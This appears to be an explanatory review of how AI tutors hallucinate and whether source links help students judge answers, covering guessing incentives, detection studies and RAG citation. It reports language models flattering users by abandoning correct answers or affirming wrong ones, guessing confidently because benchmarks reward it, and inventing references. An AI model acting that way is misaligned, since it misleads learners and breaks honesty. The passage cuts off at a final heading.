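# Hallucinations in AI Tutors and the Effect of Source Links on Students' Trust

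## AI tutors, wrong answers and what well-placed trust means

An AI tutor is a chatbot, built on a language model, that students use for explanations, answers or practice. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are ones a teacher or university has set up for one course. All of them sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the system's sources do not support. A common remedy is to add citations, which here means any pointers from an answer to a source, such as links, numbered notes, slide numbers or quoted passages. Citations are meant to give students better grounds for trusting an answer by letting them check it.

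Suppose a history student asks her AI tutor when the Cornish borough of Grampound lost its seats in the British Parliament. The tutor answers that it lost them in 1832, under the Great Reform Act, which abolished dozens of boroughs with hardly any voters, and links to an encyclopedia article on the Act. The date is wrong. Parliament disfranchised Grampound for bribery in 1821. But anyone who knows a little about the period would guess 1832, and the linked article is real and closely related.

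If the student opens the article, she will find a long account of a law that did abolish many places like Grampound. To catch the mistake, she would have to notice that Grampound is missing from the list and infer that this law did not abolish it. She might instead take the link itself as a sign that the answer is right, and put 1832 in her essay. Or she might distrust everything the tutor tells her, including its good explanation of why the Act passed. Asking the tutor whether it is sure would not help much. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that language models often apologize and replace a correct answer with a wrong one when a user challenges them.

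A specialist in the period would doubt the date at once, but the student asked because she is not a specialist. The basic difficulty with errors in tutoring is that the people who most need an answer are the least able to judge it. Passi and colleagues expect novices to need more help and more reminders to check what a system tells them. They also find that people often treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the same concern about learners. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy because a language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

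### What tutors offer, and how they go wrong

*LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys AI tutors that track a student's progress, break a topic into steps, adjust the difficulty and use outside tools such as calculators and search engines. It lists hallucination and overreliance among the main obstacles to using such systems in education.

AI tutors can help students. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners with little prior knowledge practiced with a Socratic tutor, one that leads the learner toward the answer step by step. With its guidance they resolved 64% of their errors, and 89% of those who made a mistake resolved at least one. A student who ignored such a tutor would have missed that help, so distrusting every AI tutor can also hurt students. A simpler use of the technology, adding a personalized explanation to the standard one, showed no evidence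 of improving learning.

Some tutor errors concern the student's own work. *EduWild* (2026), a study of how teacher-configured chatbots fail in real-world use, has a category called "missed error", in which the chatbot overlooks a mistake or affirms a wrong answer. In its example, the chatbot congratulates a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54. The opposite category, "false error", covers correct work that the chatbot marks as wrong, such as a valid proof that differs from the model answer. Source links look much less useful for these errors than for a wrong date, because no textbook assesses the proof a particular student has just written.

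### Why language models hallucinate

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and both contribute to hallucinations. In the first, pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous body of text so that it assigns high probability to the kind of text people write. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

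Their proof ties writing to a simpler task, sorting. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random, and ask which are which. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely wrote errors would therefore sort well, and it follows that a model which sorts badly must also write errors. In symbols,

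error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. When the facts follow no pattern, sorting is close to coin-tossing. The sorting error rate is then near one half, and the bound on the error rate is near one.

Birthdays are the standard example. A person's name gives no clue to the date, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three popular chatbots asked for the title of his dissertation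 each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. The Grampound answer is similar, except that a pattern exists and is misleading, since most such boroughs did lose their seats in 1832.

A model could still avoid false answers by always replying "I don't know", but it would be useless both as a language model and as a tutor. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models for the fact that developers do not simply train the guessing away in the later stage, post-training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess, much as students learn to leave no blanks on a multiple-choice exam.

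Human preferences can also encourage hallucination. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model, however well trained, can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, presumably including a refusal, so the result is less discouraging for tutoring than it sounds. The same paper cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If so, developers could use those signals when training a model to decline to answer.

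### How often current models guess

The models on offer in late 2026 differ enormously in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall, run by an independent firm that compares AI models, with questions from business, the humanities and social sciences, science and mathematics, health, law and software. Its "hallucination rate" has a precise definition:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

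The rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly. It measures how often the model guesses when it would have done better to decline, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only selected users had access to the two Gemini models then. Newer models do not always have lower rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%, and Carbon guesses more than Argon although it is the newer model.

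Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, which is just under 5% of all questions. Argon answered 48% correctly and about 2% wrongly. The firm's article gives Opus 5.5 a net score of 48, and the two Gemini scores fit a rule of percentage right minus percentage wrong. If the same rule applies to Opus 5.5, it was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. It therefore gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also nearly four times as many false ones. Among answers that were either fully right or wrong, about one in five from Opus was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen from Carbon.

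These figures are a poor estimate of the error rate in an introductory course, because the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, and a tutor explaining fractions is much more reliable. Many tutors also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from course materials before answering, though Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers systems that search as well. The figures are better evidence of how models behave on questions at the limit of what they can answer. This behavior matters because a student who receives a confident guess has no particular reason to look elsewhere, as they would if the tutor said "I don't know."

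The gap between 4% and 59% also suggests that guessing depends heavily on developers' choices, as one would expect from the argument about tests. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential benchmarks to stop penalizing admissions of ignorance. Artificial Analysis has moved some way in that direction. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its main index now gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination on this test, alongside 10% for accuracy.

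### Trust, reliance and telling right from wrong

As long as AI tutors make some errors, it matters how students respond to those errors. Trust here means how far a person believes that an answer or a system is correct, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, and researchers usually measure it by whether the person adopts the answer. Trust and reliance don't always match. For example, a student with an essay due at midnight may rate the tutor as unreliable and still copy its answer.

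Passi and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Appropriate reliance requires some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A simple measure of this ability is discrimination, which is the rate at which a person accepts correct answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones.

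In an invented example of how the measure works, a tutor answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Learner A accepts every answer. Learner B is warier and accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, or 80% of each. Learner C accepts 81 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones.

| Learner | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
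| A | 90 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 0 points |
| B | 72 (80%) | 8 (80%) | 0 points |
| C | 81 (90%) | 3 (30%) | 60 points |

B is more distrustful than A but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of the 80 answers B accepts, 72 are right, which is 90%, the same proportion A gets by accepting everything. B rejects 18 correct answers without improving the accuracy of the ones accepted. Of the 84 answers C accepts, 81 are right, or about 96%.

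However, a learner who discriminates better does not always make more good decisions. If good decisions are right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, A makes 90, B makes 74 and C makes 88. A, who believes everything, comes out slightly ahead of C, who has real judgment, because the tutor is usually right. C has given up 9 correct answers to avoid 7 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It probably is if a rejected answer only sends the student to the textbook, while a false belief lasts until the exam.

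Passi and colleagues discuss a related point from Fok and Weld. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, it makes sense for the person to accept the AI's advice when uncertain, even though it will occasionally be wrong. On this view, we should judge reliance by what the person could reasonably expect, not by how each case turned out. Learner A's policy is then quite sensible for someone with no way to check the answers, though a good citation might provide one.

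Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. If a tutor gets 90 of 100 answers right, a student who feels 90% sure of every answer matches the tutor's overall record but cannot tell which ten are wrong. Calibration is more useful when it is more specific. It helps to know that a tutor is good on the causes of the Reform Act and unreliable on the dates of small boroughs, and it helps more to know that a particular date has no support in the page the tutor links to.

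### Two meanings of "restoring trust"

People who hope that source links will restore students' trust may want students to believe the tutor more on average than they did before. Or they may want students to believe its right answers more and its wrong answers less.

Suppose adding links made Learner B behave like Learner A. B would accept 100% of answers instead of 80%, and discrimination would stay at zero. With this tutor, B would still benefit somewhat, accepting 18 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. With a tutor that was right only half the time, B would accept 10 more of each.

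If the links led Learner B to judge answers as well as Learner C, B would accept 84 answers instead of 80. A trust questionnaire might miss such a small rise, but discrimination would go from 0 to 60 points. If Learner A improved to the same level, A would accept 84 answers instead of 100, so A's trust would probably fall. In a study that recorded only trust ratings, that improvement would look like a failure.

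## What students say about wrong answers, and whether they can spot them

Most students seem to know that AI tutors make mistakes. Duke University's *AI Accuracy and Limitations* summarizes a survey in which 75% of students agreed that AI gives inaccurate answers, 94% that it is not equally accurate in all fields, and 90% that its limitations should be disclosed. Duke gives no sample size or date, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but students interviewed elsewhere have also expressed plenty of doubt about AI's accuracy.

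Doubt of this kind does not mean that students can tell right answers from wrong ones. Learner B in the earlier example rejected a fifth of each. To measure this ability, researchers have to give students answers they already know to be right or wrong, and record which ones the students accept. Few researchers have done this. Many more have asked students what errors they have noticed and what would help, which is easier, but the results are harder to interpret.

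### The errors students remember

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students at one university three open questions in fall 2025: what hallucinations they had met, how they recognize them, and why they think hallucinations happen. Of the 87 comments on the first question that described a specific kind of problem, nearly a quarter concerned wrong or non-existent sources, more than any other kind. One student asked for a journal paper and got a PDF that university students had shared. Another asked where an answer had come from and received references to things that do not exist.

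Many students therefore come to source links with some suspicion already. They have seen a tutor invent the very thing that is supposed to vouch for it. (Audits, which a later section covers, give a better idea of how often this happens.)

Invented facts were the next most common complaint. One student checked an AI-written biography of a scientist online and found that some of the dates and achievements were wrong or made up. Several students said the errors were convincing. In one case, code for a small circuit board looked correct but did not work. About 14% of the comments were about answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. These answers are annoying, but calling them hallucinations stretches the word well beyond false or unsupported statements.

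Students said that when they pushed back, the model sometimes went in a loop, offering a fix that failed, then another, then the first one again. At other times it agreed too easily, which researchers call sycophancy. One student reported that if you supply a worked solution, the model will solve the problem again your way even when your way is wrong. Arguing with a tutor is therefore a poor way to check an answer, because the tutor may stick to a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

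The complaints don't reliably show which errors are most common, because students could only report the errors they noticed. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that fabricated sources come first because they are easy to catch, since a student only has to search for the title. Noticing flawed reasoning takes expertise. The students mostly reported errors in programming, mathematics and electrical engineering, the fields they knew best, as one would expect if people need to know a subject to notice errors in it.

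*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) evaluates feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. Some of the model's errors were easy to see. It faulted an answer of €0.30 where the expected answer was 30 cents, and it brought birds and fishes into a question about owners of dogs and cats. Such errors waste time and frustrate students, but a student who confidently spots one may learn something by working out what went wrong. Other errors were well-phrased but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, which a student could simply absorb. The paper describes these as likely to do more lasting damage. If that is right, surveys that ask students which errors they remember overrepresent the less harmful kind.

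### Why students think tutors get things wrong

Of the 63 engineering students, 52 offered an explanation for hallucination, and many understood it fairly well. Among the comments that blamed the way models generate text, over 40% mentioned predicting the next word from statistical patterns. Several students said that the model has to produce an answer whether or not it has a correct one. This last point resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing.

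Other students pictured the model as a search engine that looks up answers in a database and invents one when the entry is missing. On this view, a complete database would stop hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues proved that errors are expected even when the training text contains no false sentences. A few students had stranger theories, for example that the algorithm contains a bug or that hallucination occurs when "tokens get very large".

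The database picture also appears outside this group. Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 students at three American universities between April and June 2023 for *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*. One student described ChatGPT as a repository of what it has learned, "like a database", that could not go beyond 2021.

This misconception matters more when an answer includes a link, because a student who thinks the tutor looks things up will naturally assume it found the answer there. In the Grampound case, she would assume that the encyclopedia article gives the date as 1832 and that opening it would only confirm this. Whether an answer actually came from the linked page depends on how the tutor attaches its sources. None of these studies tested whether students who understand language models better are more careful with links,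 though it seems likely.

### How students say they check

When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked how students recognize a hallucination, slightly more than half of the 96 usable comments described judging by feel. In these comments, the answer seemed illogical, was too long or too vague, or used "big words to make it seem intelligent". The other 46% described verifying the answer. Of these, 70% involved an outside check, such as the professor's slides, a textbook, a web search or running the code. The remaining 30% involved asking the same model again, or asking it for its source or how confident it was. So only about a third of all the comments mentioned checking the answer against anything outside the model.

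Judging by feel is an odd method for students who had just described the errors as convincing, because it catches nonsense but doesn't catch a wrong answer that reads exactly like a right one.

Asking a question again exposes only some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for the same birthday three times and got three different dates, and a student who saw that would know the model was guessing. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, put each of 20 mechanics questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a hundred times. But on two of the questions, the model picked the same wrong option every time. A student who repeated either question would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

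In Choi and colleagues' interviews, students were more willing to check answers for coursework than for cooking, for facts and code than for poems, and when a professor had stressed the need. Students who already trusted ChatGPT saw less reason to check. Time was a common obstacle. One student said they probably wouldn't evaluate an answer if they were in a hurry, another said it depended on the deadline, and a third said answers came instantly but could take a long time to check. Checking can still take a long time when an answer includes links, because students can find the source faster but still have to read it.

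Another interviewee said a quick look was enough if he or she already knew the answer, but that answers on a completely new subject had to be verified. This rule depends on people judging accurately what they already know. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* examined how people studying science and technology online dealt with a chatbot's factual errors. Li, one of the researchers, told Stevens Institute of Technology that participants who saw no conflict between the chatbot and their own knowledge felt no need to check, and that this approach may fail for those with little or incorrect knowledge. A student who vaguely remembers that the Great Reform Act abolished the rotten boroughs will think 1832 is the right date for Grampound, so her background knowledge makes the error harder to catch.

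Li reports that newcomers to a topic did not always follow the rule either, and sometimes assumed the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, attribute missed errors to a mix of overtrust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. The last two would affect even a student who knew the tutor might be wrong.

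### What students want from a link

*Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (Dan, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that students want sources. Dan surveyed 57 students in Georgia Tech's online master's program in computer science about twelve academic tasks, from formatting citations to solving quantitative problems. Inaccurate information was their most frequent concern across the tasks. In a follow-up survey, Dan asked how AI systems should address it, and sources were the dominant theme among the 53 students who gave usable answers. One student suggested "always returning a clickable link to a source so it can be easily validated".

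Besides links, students asked for a percentage showing how factual each answer was likely to be, visible reasoning, warnings "not in fine print", and a notice when the system could not answer. One student objected to features that make AI seem trustworthy, arguing that they obscure how AI can deceive. That student identified the difference between raising trust and making it depend on whether answers are correct.

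Dan does not report how many students raised each theme. The question also asked for features, and a link is an obvious one to suggest. The replies are good evidence that these students would welcome links, but weak evidence that they would open them and no evidence of how opening them would affect their judgment.

Students in other studies say similar things. In Choi and colleagues' interviews, conducted when the basic version of ChatGPT did not show its sources, one student said that seeing where information came from would let you know whether it was trustworthy. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who said that citations would overcome their hesitation to trust AI over human experts. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, by Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026),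 a high school student thought a physics chatbot would be more trustworthy if it drew on textbooks the student had uploaded.

In these remarks, some students want a source so they can check the answer, while others treat its presence as a good sign in itself. Similarly, some students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey took a lack of sources as a sign of hallucination. This rule of thumb has some merit if tutors cite sources only when they have good ones. If a tutor attaches a link to everything, every answer will pass, including the Grampound one.

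One of Choi and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, said that web searches turn up people's opinions, whereas ChatGPT seemed to give an unbiased answer and was therefore better for serious work. To someone who thinks this way, a visible source might make an answer look less objective, because it shows that a particular person wrote it. This was one student in 2023, but the example shows that a link could either raise or lower trust.

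Dan's figures also suggest that easy checking encourages students to use AI. Students used AI for debugging code about as much as they thought ideal, but used it less than they thought ideal for quantitative problems. Dan attributes this to the fact that you can run code to see whether it works, while errors in a derivation are hard to find. The survey did not test that explanation, and students may have had other reasons to do their own mathematics.

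### Trust that has little to do with truth

Some students judge an answer by whether it uses methods they have learned, and not only by whether it is true. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, built a mathematics tutor for Chinese junior-high students preparing for the Zhongkao, the exam for entry to senior high school. Twelve students used it for twelve days, and ten gave interviews. One student stopped reading when the tutor solved a junior-high problem with senior-high knowledge, because she had not learned it. In earlier trials of the prototype, one participant lost confidence when the tutor used the cotangent in a problem about a cube, and another rejected a solution that used vectors until the tutor redid it with junior-high methods.

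None of these students had found a mathematical error. By the definition used so far, rejecting a correct solution is underreliance. But students earn exam credit for their working as well as their answers, and a valid method from outside the syllabus can fail to earn the credit for working. A student who rejects such a solution may be making a good decision about the exam without judging the mathematics. Researchers who count only acceptances and rejections would misread this behavior.

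It also suggests that citations can do more than prove that something is true. When an answer cites a page of the class textbook, students can see that the method belongs to the course. These students seem to have been more concerned with that than with whether the answer was true, and a link to a general website would not have shown it.

Younger children can use "trust" in a sense even further from truth. Ozturk and colleagues had 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 design their own chatbots. The researchers analyzed 34 chatbots built by middle school students, aged 10 to 13, as hobby projects. The students had set up ten of these to give wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student, who had made a science chatbot and a deliberately false one, called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". This use of the word makes sense, but it means that a trust rating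 from a twelve-year-old may measure whether the system behaves as intended.

The children could also set how confident their chatbots sounded, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average setting was 2.68 for elementary school students, 2.62 for middle school students and 2.29 for high school students. High school students instead made their chatbots more transparent about their limits. The age groups attended different programs with different lessons, so age may not explain the difference. Middle and high school students rated their own awareness of hallucination higher after the workshop, yet some still saw confidence as desirable and built chatbots that sounded as certain as possible.

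### What happens when students face a wrong answer

Deutsch and Oca's study is the only one here that gives both detection rates and false alarms. They showed 38 engineering students four physics problems, each with a short solution from GPT-5.1. Two solutions were right and two were wrong. Without using AI, the students said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
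|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. One sentence in the results section reverses this comparison, but the counts are clear. Their discrimination was 71 points, better than the 60 for Learner C, the good judge in the invented example. On this evidence, engineering students can be quite good at catching errors in basic physics, and they more often err by rejecting correct solutions.

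If students kept these rates with a tutor that was right 90 times out of 100, they would accept about 71 of the 90 right answers and just under one of the 10 wrong ones. Almost everything they accepted would be true, but they would also reject 19 right answers. That much caution might be very useful before an exam but a waste of time on a routine exercise.

Students would probably spot errors at different rates in real studying. The survey told them to look for mistakes, and half the solutions contained one, so they were in a different frame of mind from someone who has just had twenty good answers from a tutor. The problems were also multiple-choice questions on material the students had taken or were taking, so they could work out the answer for themselves, unlike the history student with the Grampound question. The participants had volunteered in response to flyers and mailing lists, and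 may well have been keener or more knowledgeable than their classmates.

*Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, a much larger study by Dang and Nguyen, found much worse performance. They put a false answer from ChatGPT-3.5 into graded coursework for 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school. Only 20% identified the hallucination, even though the students had course materials, time and a grade at stake. The task was worth 15% of the assessment grade, and the instructions were to judge the econometrics and ignore the style, according to Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*

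Several differences could explain the gap between 92% and 20%. Econometrics may be harder to judge than introductory mechanics. Students can catch half the errors on a yes-or-no question by guessing. The coursework required them to identify what was wrong, and some may have sensed an error without being able to identify it. Selection probably matters too, since the coursework was compulsory and Deutsch and Oca's survey was voluntary. The age of ChatGPT-3.5 is a less likely explanation, because an older model's errors should, if anything, be easier to spot.

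In *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, a follow-up paper, Dang and Nguyen write in one place that 20% of the students failed to detect the error and in another that 20% succeeded. The original paper's abstract and the follow-up survey's wording both support the second version. More importantly, neither paper reports how often students judged a correct AI answer to be wrong, so readers cannot calculate how well students told correct answers from wrong ones, and a class that called every answer wrong might have scored well on this task.

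Two other results fall between the extremes. Deutsch and Oca cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which participants missed errors in nearly 40% of cases when judging ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, and 44% accurate in complex clinical scenarios. Detection evidently varies widely with the task, so a single rate for how often students spot hallucinations would mean little.

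Ozturk and colleagues had children test a chatbot builder that secretly rewrote some replies to be fluent but wrong. It did this whenever another model classified the child's instructions to the chatbot as unclear, unspecific or incoherent, and stopped once the instructions improved. All the children encountered rewritten replies during testing, but how often depended on their own instructions. The paper does not report how many of the errors they noticed, so it gives no detection rate for children.

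A middle school student whose chatbot had been hallucinating a lot added a rule telling it always to double-check its information. The student said this had helped a lot, citing the words "double check the information", which now appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. The chatbot may really have become more careful, but a more specific rule was also the kind of change that would make the platform stop inserting errors. The student had no way of knowing this, and took a statement about checking as proof that checking had occurred. A link under an answer can similarly encourage students to assume that the answer has been checked.

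### Whether distrustful students detect more

There is some evidence that people who doubt AI are better at spotting its errors. Li reports that participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often. A summary of *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* links better detection to skepticism toward AI, strong academic performance and writing skill. If doubt itself makes students better judges, teachers could simply tell them to trust AI less.

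Both findings are correlations, and students' knowledge of the subject could explain them. A student who is good at econometrics may catch more of ChatGPT's mistakes in it and come to distrust ChatGPT as a result. In that case, telling a weaker student to be skeptical would make her more skeptical but no better at spotting mistakes. General suspicion could also produce this pattern, as it does for Learner B.

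Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more frequently scored worse (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Students who were more confident in their ability to detect hallucinations may also have scored worse (−0.30, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). They present this as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations, but the score counted correct judgments on all four problems, including the two that GPT-5.1 got right. Of the 38 students' 22 mistakes, 16 were rejections of a correct solution. The heavy users may therefore have been more gullible, known less physics, or even been more suspicious, and we can't tell which from the published correlation.

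In the Stevens study, people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, as were non-native English speakers. Experience therefore appears to help in this study and hurt in the other, but the two studies measured different things. People who use AI often have not necessarily learned how it fails, and reporting an error takes some willingness to speak up as well as the ability to notice it. For now, I would not expect either frequent use or stated caution to identify the students who need help.

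Dang and Nguyen tried to change students' attitudes by telling a randomly chosen group, two months after the coursework, how few of their classmates had caught the error. They then asked everyone about their confidence and worries, but only 43 students replied. They write that the informed students became less confident and more worried, but their results table shows the reverse, with average confidence of 3.35 out of 4 among the informed students and 1.69 among the others. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment does not support either conclusion. Even then, it could not show whether the information helped students detect errors, because they did not judge any new answers.

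### Distrusting a tutor and using it anyway

Many students who doubt AI use it constantly. The eight students Pal and colleagues interviewed said this most plainly. They spent 60 to 75 minutes comparing pairs of explanations about electrical circuits, one from a human and one from an AI, some correct and some not. The explanations were unlabeled at first. The researchers later labeled each one as human or AI, and in one round they swapped the labels.

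The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI because teaching assistants know the subject and where people struggle. But they avoided asking teaching assistants for help because they feared looking incompetent or didn't want to be a bother. One student considered AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another knew that AI hallucinates but valued being able to check it privately, and admitted using it more than was probably wise.

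The Chinese junior-high students had similar motives. One told Feng and colleagues that she was scared her teacher would mock her for asking a dumb question. Another liked avoiding the awkwardness of raising a hand in class. For both groups, the alternative to an unreliable tutor was often no help, or help they would be embarrassed to ask for.

Students can use a tutor heavily without trusting it much. A student who believes a tutor is right only 70% of the time can still be better off asking it late at night, especially if she can test the answer or only needs a hint to get started. The danger is that she will hand in the answer unchecked despite her doubts.

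Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on perceived competence, while reliance depends on convenience and social comfort. They warn that better accuracy or explanations may not reduce overreliance if students mainly use the tutor for convenience. This is plausible, and it would apply to links as well. A link might make a student feel better about a habit she already had. It might also make checking quick enough to become part of that habit, which would be an improvement even if she used the tutor just as much.

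The interviews don't show which is more likely. With eight computer science students, they show that distrust and heavy use can go together, but not how often they do. Pal and colleagues also measured reliance through comparisons and stated preferences, and did not track how the students used AI in their own coursework. Their materials included correct and incorrect explanations from both kinds of source, but they report themes from the interviews and no acceptance rates, so we don't know whether the students' low opinion of AI helped them reject its wrong explanations. The students also predicted that citations would win them over, but they may not act as they predict, since they know they already use AI more than they think they should.

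## How tutors attach sources to answers, and what designers expect of them

How much a citation should reassure a student depends partly on how the tutor produced it. Some tutors look up passages first and write their answers from them, while others write an answer and then look for pages to go with it. A language model with no search tool can also make up a reference, since a plausible title is no harder to generate than a plausible date. This probably explains many of the non-existent sources students complain about. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (Haupt, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which an early version of GPT-4 was asked for ten papers on reducing hallucination and listed nine that did not exist.

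The course tutors described below mostly search for sources before writing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers favor this order too. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that 58% of the methods that use outside evidence search first, while 18% write first and search afterwards.

### One question, step by step

Suppose the history student's university has set up a tutor for her course on British politics, and she asks it when Grampound lost its seats. Before she asks, the tutor's software has already extracted the text of the course materials and cut it into short passages. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) describes a tutor at Trinity College Dublin for which this was done with lecture slides, announcements, code and automatic transcripts of the lectures.

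Errors can enter even at this stage. The slide itself may be wrong, or a bad scan may turn 1821 into 1827. Splitting the text into passages can also separate a fact from its subject. If one passage ends by saying that Grampound's voters were notorious for selling their votes, and the next begins "In 1821 Parliament abolished the borough", the passage with the date no longer contains the borough's name. Longer passages make such splits rarer but bring in more irrelevant text. In *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026) built a tutor for the course platform Moodle and got the best results with passages of 512 characters in technical subjects and 1,000 in the humanities.

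Next, the software turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the student asks her question, the software turns that into a vector as well and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

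Closeness between vectors mostly reflects topic and wording, and is a poor guide to whether a passage is true. "Grampound lost its seats in 1821" and "Grampound lost its seats in 1832" would get very similar vectors. The student's question is also close to every passage about boroughs losing their seats, and her course probably has far more of those about 1832 than about 1821. A keyword search helps because "Grampound" is a rare word. The Trinity tutor combines both kinds of search, re-ranks the results and passes the best ten to the language model. When Ostrowska and colleagues increased the number of passages from ten to fifteen, the tutor retrieved more irrelevant material and no more relevant material.

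In *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) describe CourseChat, their tutor for business students at the University of Lethbridge. They tested it with 400 scripted student messages across five courses. For 93 of the messages, the search found no passage above the minimum relevance score. In twelve of these cases the tutor intentionally refused to leave the assigned module, and fifteen were follow-ups to quiz questions. The other 66 covered 24 topics, and when the designers asked about those topics in cleaner wording, they found material on 19. A student could easily conclude from a failed search that her course doesn't cover a topic when it does.

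Follow-up questions are a particular problem because they can leave out the subject. If the student then asks "Who got them afterwards?", the software has to work out from the conversation that "them" means Grampound's seats before it searches. In the five courses, CourseChat's old method for doing this kept the intended topic in only 23% to 40% of scripted follow-ups. A new method raised this to between 90% and 100% without changing the language model.

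The software then puts the passages, the question and recent conversation into a prompt. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) evaluates a tutor whose prompt includes an instruction to answer only from the retrieved teaching materials and to avoid speculating when the evidence is thin. Despite this instruction, the model can still misread a passage or answer from what it learned in training. Even when the prompt includes the 1821 passage, the model might answer 1832 because several other passages mention that date.

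The model usually writes the citation along with the answer, as a marker such as [3], and the application makes the marker clickable. The model may pick the wrong number. In CourseChat, clicking the marker opens a card with an excerpt and, where available, the chapter, section or page. The interface also shows a relevance score, which measures how well the passage matches the query. A student could easily mistake a high score for a high chance that the answer is right, and Shapiro and Lindemann carefully distinguish the two.

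### A working link under a wrong answer

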